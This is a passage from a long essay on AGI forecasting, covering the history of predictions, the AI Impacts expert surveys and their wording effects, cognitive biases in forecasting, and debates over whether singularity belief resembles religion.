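Individual forecasters have followed different patterns. I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. These forecasts looked 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, roughly matching the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept to 2029 since 1999, so the wait he predicts has fallen from thirty years to three.

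Until the mid-2010s, public predictions as a whole best fit the pattern in which AGI stays a constant number of years away. In the edited database, the correlation between the year a prediction was made and how many years away it placed AGI is 0.13. The correlation would be negative if forecasters had kept predicting the same date. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AGI a similar number of years away, and chance could easily explain the differences. Judging by eye from a chart of predictions and surveys, Muehlhauser (2016) thought the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident.

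But this evidence covers a short period, since most of the predictions in the database were made within twenty years of one another. The few older ones don't fit the joke very well. All six from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If those six were typical, the predicted wait grew after the founders' early forecasts failed.

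It can also be reasonable to keep forecasting that AGI is twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, and insight, which they can't. Suppose AGI needs one new idea, and the chance that someone will have it is 3.4% in any year. The median wait is then twenty years, and after ten years without the idea, the median remaining wait is still twenty. A forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" has made no mistake, although after several decades she should begin to doubt the 3.4%.

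The surveys seem to show the expected wait shrinking slowly rather than staying fixed. The median fell from fifty years in the 1972 poll to about 28 in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, and to 24 for HLMI in AI Impacts' survey of 2023, so the predicted date moved about one year later for every two years that passed. But the three surveys asked different people about different levels of ability. AI Impacts' own surveys are better evidence of a trend because they repeated nearly the same question. By 2023 their date for HLMI had moved earlier, which could not happen if forecasters always gave the same number of years.

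## How do question wording and errors of judgment shift the answer?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the year by which they see a 50% chance of HLMI has moved from 2061 to 2042. But in the latest round, researchers who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave 2098. The two groups were similar and knew similar things about AI, so most of the 56-year difference must come from the questions. Psychologists have also found errors of judgment that could make AGI forecasts earlier or later, though hardly anyone has tested for them in those forecasts.

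### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it found email addresses for 92% of these researchers and first tried the survey on about 2,000 of them. It offered payment to half of this group, compared the response rates, and then promised $50 to everyone who took part.

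*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, researchers answered that survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

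| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 (45 years ahead) | 2136 (120 years) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, probably because of rounding. The forecast distance for HLMI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. If researchers had kept forecasting 2061, it would have fallen by eight years.

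Forecasts changed most between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new venues don't explain the change, since respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. But for the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both years, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. The long-range dates therefore seem only loosely connected to what researchers expect machines to do in the next decade.

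With such low response rates, the people who replied could differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This is some evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, as they may dominate public statements about AGI, but it also means that most respondents were estimating the date of an event they had not thought much about.

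### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these points to estimate that person's probability by each year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which may be a year that no respondent named.

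Adamczewski (2024) repeated the calculation for 2023 with other methods in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors had little effect on the overall result.

The type of average had a larger effect. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts uses the mean, which puts an 80% chance of FAOL as late as 2843, because some respondents still think it very unlikely centuries from now. Adamczewski used the median and combined the answers about tasks and occupations. He got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

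A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In the combined results, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had a settled belief about HLMI, both questions would produce the same curve. In 2023, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

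The raw answers show the same thing. Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years. Others, asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for 40 years. The headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in each of the first three rounds.

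Nobody has established why this happens. People asked for a year may assume the event will happen and think only about when. People asked for a probability can answer that it won't, and many did. The median chance they gave for FAOL within ten years was 0%. People may also treat the years in the question as a hint about what answer is sensible.

### Every task or every occupation

The HLMI question covers every task, and the FAOL question every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in all four rounds, researchers put FAOL at least 56 years after HLMI.

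Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI.

One explanation is that people who read about occupations think of employers, laws and unions, which could delay automation long after it becomes possible. AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", but some may have ignored this. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the survey for RAND, wrote that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts FAOL's definition, and researchers answering the survey could have made the same mistake.

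The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This probably explains only part of the gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the average chance of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110. For the assumption alone to account for the drop to 50%, roughly the chance of FAOL by then, respondents would have to see about a 38% chance that some disaster will stop AI research for good (0.62 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5).

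The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, researchers had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it too. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace priests until 2150 can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. People who answered the HLMI question were not asked to think of such an occupation first. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but AI Impacts could test this explanation by putting the same prompt before the HLMI question.

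Adamczewski found that other writers quote the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than its date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Nothing in the survey justifies favoring the HLMI date, and doing so makes AGI look much closer.

### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. Their definition of HLMI required it to match people only in most professions.

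| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040, the same as among members of the AGI conferences, who were the most hopeful group and supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom also asked only for the year when a given probability would be reached, rather than the probability at a given year. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking for years produces earlier dates. The median excluded the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%.

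At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people answered a much stricter question. They had to give the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

An easier definition produces earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said such a system already existed and another 24% expected one within two years. The definition is only part of the reason for these early dates, because the poll was small and AI had improved a great deal since December 2024.

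The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts acknowledges this and blames the companies for now publishing less at the conferences it draws on. These researchers see new systems first and may expect HLMI sooner than academics do. But even if they should have made up a tenth of the 2023 sample and were all certain of HLMI by 2040, adding them would move the 50% date only from 2047 to about 2044, a much smaller change than either wording effect.

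*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of economists, policy experts, highly cited scientists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert still expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do. Superforecasters sometimes predict earlier dates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel estimated when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

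### Overconfidence

In an experiment from the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unfamiliar figure, such as the number of cars imported in a year. If the students had been right 98% of the time, about 20 of the 1,000 ranges would have missed the true figure, but 426 did.

Experts make the same mistake in their own fields. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* covers more than 82,000 probability estimates about politics and economics from 284 professional commentators. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple statistical rules were more accurate than the commentators. Experts who explained most things by one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in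 their own specialty.

Nobody can directly measure overconfidence about AGI while AGI is still in the future, but the respondents' disagreement is indirect evidence of it. Researchers who have read much the same papers cannot all be judging the evidence well if some put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and others put it above 60%. Overconfidence makes the range around a date too narrow without making the date itself too early or too late. A hedgehog who trusts the growth of computing power will be too sure that AGI is close, and one who believes that machines can never truly understand anything will be too sure that it isn't.

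### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In the classic experiment, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when they assumed that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", their estimates averaged only 49 days.

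The planning fallacy would make AGI forecasts too early. The missed dates for robotaxis look like examples of it, but the companies also had customers and investors to impress, so their public dates may not have been their honest estimates. Its effect on AGI forecasts remains a conjecture. It is more likely to affect a company forecasting its own work than a professor forecasting someone else's, because Buehler and his colleagues found that people don't underestimate how long others will take.

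### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number obviously had nothing to do with the question.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after reading the odds of some rare events. Besides anchoring people, the examples may have shown them how to express a very small chance. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible, because they know the subject and are used to working with numbers.

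The evidence that anchoring affects forecast dates is weaker. The years in the AI Impacts questions could act as anchors, and so could Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045, which many researchers must have heard. No published experiment seems to have shown researchers randomly assigned dates before asking for their own forecasts. Anchoring could make a forecast earlier or later, depending on which date the forecaster heard first.

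### The conjunction fallacy

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how easily people forget this. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

They also tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow, and its average was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed more believable even though it was less likely.

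Detailed scenarios of AGI could have the same effect on readers. A month-by-month story in which a company automates its research and has a superintelligence by 2028 may make 2028 seem more likely than the date alone would. An equally detailed story about a financial crash and a ban on large data centres would make readers expect AGI later. This too is conjecture. The HLMI and FAOL answers break the same rule of logic, since respondents gave HLMI, the more demanding event, the higher probability, but detail can't be the cause because the HLMI question had less of it.

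A forecaster who tries to avoid this fallacy can also overcorrect. If she splits the path to AGI into ten steps and gives each a 90% chance, she gets 35% overall. That is too low if there are other ways to reach AGI, or if success at one step makes the next more likely.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, two-thirds of people commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand did not help.

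This error would make dates for AGI too late if AI's abilities are growing exponentially and continue to do so. One result from the 2023 survey is consistent with this. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Allowing for acceleration would shorten that estimate, since 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said the first half. But when AI Impacts asked directly about HLMI, the answer was 24 years.

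But HLMI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest, so a longer wait for it makes sense. Many tasks in the surveys have since become possible earlier than respondents expected, which is also consistent with this error but doesn't prove it. Von Foerster's formula for world population illustrates the opposite mistake of trusting an accelerating curve after the growth behind it has slowed.

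### Can anyone correct for these errors?

The students in Buehler's experiment took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. Stretching the 18-year wait from the 2024 survey by the same factor would move HLMI from 2042 to about 2054. Correcting for a tendency to underestimate exponential growth would move the date earlier. An estimate that is ten times too low puts an event 3.3 years too late if the quantity doubles every year, and 6.6 years too late if it doubles every two. Adding the two corrections would give a date in the late 2040s or about 2050. That date would mean very little, because nobody knows whether AI researchers make either error when they forecast HLMI, or whether the size of an error in an experiment on theses or pollution is any guide to its size in a forecast of AGI.

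People may also be tempted to correct only for other people's errors. Someone who expects AGI soon can dismiss sceptics as bad at judging exponential growth, and a sceptic can reply that AI companies underestimate how long their projects will take (the planning fallacy). Both errors are real, but neither person has shown that the other's forecast is affected.

Training does help with other kinds of forecast. In a tournament that began in 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues gave some volunteers less than an hour of instruction in probability and common errors. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were about 10% better than those of untrained volunteers. But most of the questions were settled within a year, so the volunteers also had the quick feedback that forecasters of AGI lack.

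A forecaster can make two corrections without knowing which errors affect her forecast. She can give a wider range than feels natural, because overconfidence is so common, and she can ask herself the same question in several ways. If she names 2040 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely, but gives only a 30% chance when asked how likely AGI is by 2040, she does not yet have a settled forecast. The conflict doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, but either answer alone would make her opinion look more certain than it is.

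## Is belief in a coming singularity religious?

Overconfidence and anchoring can distort a forecast even when the forecaster doesn't care about the answer, but many critics think that people who expect a singularity care a great deal. Machines that ended death would satisfy a hope that religion used to meet, and machines that killed everyone would bring about a version of the end of the world. A critic who calls the belief religious may mean that its ideas came from Christianity, that they resemble Christian ones, that they comfort people in the same way, or that no evidence would change believers' minds. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

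### Christian ancestors

The historian David Noble made the broadest case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). In his account, Christian thinkers began in the ninth century to value the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Noble follows this hope through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the people who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. His evidence is mostly what inventors and scientists wrote about their work, and many described it in religious terms. But for most of those centuries nearly every European who could write was a Christian, so a historian would find devout inventors whether or not faith had inspired their inventions.

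The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn examined a narrower line of descent in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). She grew up as an evangelical, lost her faith after studying at a Bible college, and then became absorbed in one of Kurzweil's books. She later noticed how much Kurzweil had in common with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought evolution was moving toward greater consciousness. He expected human minds to join in a layer of thought around the Earth, and the process to end in union with God at an "Omega Point". According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil also finds a purpose in the growth of order since the Big Bang, and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe.

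Fisher and Severini call a direct historical link between Teilhard's ideas and Kurzweil's "possible". The most likely intermediary is the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book and popularised the word "transhumanism", which refers to the project of overcoming the limits of body and mind through technology. Even if Kurzweil's ideas did come from Teilhard through Huxley, Kurzweil got his dates of 2029 and 2045 from trends in computing, since Teilhard set no year for the Omega Point.

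### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares works such as the Book of Revelation with popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds that they thought the change was imminent and that God had planned it. Among the modern writers, Moravec deplored the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" in death, and expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

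Some of the authors fit the comparison with religion less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Geraci also chose books that promise immortality, which are the most likely to resemble scripture. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys have written nothing like them.

Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. Shinto attributes spiritual power to natural and manufactured objects as well as to people, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. He argues that Japanese people could welcome robots without a story about escaping the body. The comparison is reasonable evidence that religion affects how people receive machines, but weaker evidence that religion produces forecasts. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese founder of the investment company SoftBank,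 predicted in 2017 that a singularity would come within about thirty years, although he had studied in California and could have picked up the idea there.

### Testing the pattern on two forecasts

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls our bodies "frail and subject to a myriad of failure modes". He then writes that the Singularity will let us overcome the limits of our bodies and brains and "live as long as we want". He adds that by the end of the century, the nonbiological part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

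The forecast of catastrophe comes from a 2023 *Time* article by Yudkowsky. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" is that everyone on Earth will die.

| Feature | Kurzweil's passage | Yudkowsky's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Fits. Bodies break down and people die | Fits poorly. People are reckless, but their present lives are worth saving |
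| An imminent break | Fits partly. The passage looks to the end of the century, though the book puts the Singularity in 2045 | Fits partly. It could happen soon, but he gives no year |
| New bodies | Fits. People overcome their biological limits | Does not fit. People die |
| A transformed realm | Fits weakly. Intelligence grows enormously, but the world itself changes only later in the book | Does not fit. Nobody survives to live in one |
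| A fixed plan | Fits partly. He thinks progress is inevitable, but no god directs it | Does not fit. Governments could stop it |

Kurzweil matches the pattern fairly well, with some exceptions that matter to a theologian. He distinguishes living as long as we want from living forever. His passage also contains no judgment, so the wicked can live as long as the good. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's objection that promises of a posthuman future conflict with most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

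Yudkowsky's forecast shares little with Revelation except the scale of the disaster. He seems closer to the pattern if we include his other writing, in which he hopes humanity will one day reach the stars. He also fits a looser outline in the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*, in which a threat to human survival leads to a rescue and then to a better age. But the rescue in that outline can be scientists deflecting an asteroid, so an astronomer who had correctly calculated that an asteroid would hit the Earth would fit it too. We therefore can't tell from a match whether a warning is false.

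### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that hopeful and fearful forecasts of AGI belong to one tradition. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement, and cosmism looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space. Rationalism is a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruism tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

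Their evidence is a history of the people and organisations involved, with quotations. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points out that many of the same people helped start several of these movements. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", wrote that science would achieve "most of the promises of religions". Torres compares AGI to God and the freezing of bodies for later revival to resurrection, and concludes that atheists who missed the hope religion gives had invented a religion of their own. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents the same ideas as a motive for much of the effort to build AGI.

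According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres grew up as an evangelical, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism as well. Torres's account is good evidence of how one believer felt, but the experience may also have made Torres quick to see the same need in others.

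Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan accepts part of it in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether AI will kill us, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

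Andreessen has used the religious label as an accusation. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Torres considers Andreessen part of the same faith as the people he accused.

A genealogy can show where an idea came from, but not how many people at an AI company believe it or whether it affects their forecasts. Few of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so most of them probably did not base their forecasts on a religious belief about it.

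### Evidence about motive

Beth Singler (2026), an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies what believers say and do through fieldwork in Britain, the United States and Japan, and among online communities. At one transhumanist event she found people who looked forward to a good life and human mastery of the future, while members of an online group expected machines to dominate them. She treats both moods as forms of anxiety, since people who put their hope in a transformed future are also worried about the present. Fieldwork of this kind can show that people in these groups feel hope and fear, but not how common those feelings are among forecasters or whether a calmer person would predict a later date.

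Only a few experiments and surveys deal with motive, and they measure attitudes to technology instead of forecasts. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people across four studies about uploading a mind to a computer. People who were more anxious about death were more accepting of uploading, which supports the idea that fear of death is one motive. But familiarity with science fiction also strongly predicted approval, and people can have that without fearing death.

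Uri Lifshin and colleagues, also in 2018, reported experiments in which reminders of death affected people's support for indefinite life extension, depending on their religious beliefs. In the best-known experiment of this type, thinking about death made people defend their worldview more strongly, but 21 laboratories that jointly tried to repeat it found no effect. Some defenders of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data.

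The evidence on religion is also mixed. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,726 American adults, at least six in ten of the most religious thought that enhancements such as brain implants would cross a line, while most of the least religious saw them as just another way for people to better themselves. We would expect this if technology replaces religion for some people, but also if religious people have moral objections to it. In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments with 2,462 people, in which thinking about God made participants more willing to accept advice from AI. Another team repeated the work and found no such effect.

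No published study seems to have measured forecasters' religiosity or fear of death and compared it with their dates for AGI. The closest evidence is a test of whether people expect AGI just before they die, which found no relation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AGI to be. The claim that religiosity or fear of death influences the dates therefore rests mainly on anecdotes and on similarities between religious texts and writing about the singularity.

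### Festinger's flying-saucer group

If a belief is immune to evidence, we should expect believers to keep it after a prediction fails. The standard example comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who claimed to receive messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

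Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, and followers who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Believers who had given up jobs and reputations could reduce this discomfort by persuading others that they had been right.

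*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes almost every step of this account, using recently unsealed notes from Festinger's papers. The group was already recruiting before December. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had published letters in a magazine, and others had worked hard to convince visiting teenagers. *When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower explained the prophecy for over an hour to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists used this as an example of how little the group recruited. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to appear, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this as an example of intense recruiting.

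The psychologists also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a high spiritual rank, and he encouraged the belief. On the night the prophecy failed, he dismissed Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken had gone back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone.

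In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and Laughead said that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". The group broke up. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy.

Kelly concedes that the members kept their belief for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in contact with aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly should have paid more attention to that wider belief, which grew stronger after the failure. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in this study do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have tested in many laboratory experiments. But the book is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit. Researchers and their observers made up about a third of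 the group, and later studies of other groups mostly found less recruiting after a failed date. One group of Baha'is lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed dates but gained fewer converts after them. Kelly adds that scholars find it easier to study the groups that survive, which makes survival look more common than it is.

### When a date for AGI passes

Some AI forecasters have admitted a mistake. McCarthy said that AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Others have set a new date, as Good did in 1962 and 1970. Kurzweil has more often reinterpreted his words, and his argument that a phone in a pocket counts as a computer in clothing resembles Laughead's remark about spirits. Musk postponed his date for AGI by a year and then announced that the singularity had begun. A forecaster can also avoid a failed prediction by giving no date. Belsunces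 Gonçalves (2025) observes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about an undefined future are nearly impossible to check.

Yudkowsky changed his view of what the singularity would bring, as well as its date. In 2000 he described it as a good thing that people should help bring about, and around 2001 he expected his own institute's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and he disowned much of his early writing. Although Torres could say that Yudkowsky exchanged heaven for hell within the same religion, the change is hard to explain as a defence against a failed prophecy, because he gave reasons for it and made it before his deadline had passed.

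These are a few famous people, and nobody has counted how often forecasters respond in each way. It is also not always irrational to go on expecting AGI after a missed date. Martin was certain of the day, so its passing refuted her. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 60% to a theory on which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2025, and 40% to a theory on which it had a 2% chance. After 2025 passes without AGI, her confidence in the first theory should be

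(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 43%

A second failure of the same kind would reduce it to about 28%. She can reasonably keep the theory for a while, but she should hold it less firmly after each failure unless other evidence offsets the failure. If her confidence never falls, it is fair to compare her belief to faith.

Many forecasters respond to evidence. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, for example, gave earlier dates after the release of ChatGPT. But we can't tell much from that about how they would respond to evidence that progress was slower than they expected.

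### Does the resemblance matter?

Yudkowsky answered the general argument in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. He argued that flying-saucer cults would exist whether or not aliens were visiting Earth, so the cults are no evidence against aliens. In the same way, people who long for immortality would welcome the idea of a singularity whether or not one was coming. Kurzweil replies that accepting the Singularity is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding".

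The philosopher David Chalmers showed that the belief needs little from religion. In *The Singularity* (2010) he set out Good's argument as a series of premises: people will build human-level AI, that AI will lead to something more intelligent, and this will lead to superintelligence, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. He allowed centuries for the first step. A reader can reject any of these premises without knowing what Chalmers hopes for, and the argument does not conclude that people will become immortal or that the world will be better.

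Brennan makes a similar point about the dispute with Torres. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about facts, and neither can settle those by examining the other's need for meaning. Geraci does not claim that a religious structure makes the predictions false, though in *Engineering Prophecies* he doubts that immortal robots will replace biological life, partly because prophetic books have such a poor record. That record counts against AI forecasts only to the extent that forecasters arrive at them the way prophets do, and a measured trend in computing is a different sort of evidence from a vision.

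### Truth and trust

A forecaster's motives matter more when we have to take her word for something. Suppose a listener puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%. A careful forecaster would predict AGI by then 80% of the time if it was really coming, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. When she does predict it, the listener's estimate should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

Now suppose another forecaster wants AGI so badly that he would predict it 90% of the time in either case. The same calculation leaves the listener at 30%, because his prediction gives her no information. It also gives her no reason to go below 30%, as she would if she treated his hope as evidence that he was wrong.

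She can still learn from his arguments if she can check them. Moravec hoped to escape death by becoming software, but the computing power he forecast arrived on time or early. His hopes are a better reason to distrust the parts of his forecast that depended on his judgment, such as how soon anyone would know how to write the software.

The same applies to fear. Someone terrified of extinction may overestimate its probability, or she may be terrified because she has looked at the evidence. Sceptics can have motives too. A scholar whose skills AGI would make obsolete has a reason to hope that it is far away, and Torres, who has left two faiths, may be inclined to see someone else's forecast as religious. These motives don't make their objections wrong, and readers can check the objections in the same way as the forecasts.

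## Do interests and expectations shape AGI forecasts?

Money, careers and national rivalry can bias a forecast as much as hope or fear can. A forecast can also affect when AGI arrives, because investors who believe it is close spend more on building it, which may bring it about sooner.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

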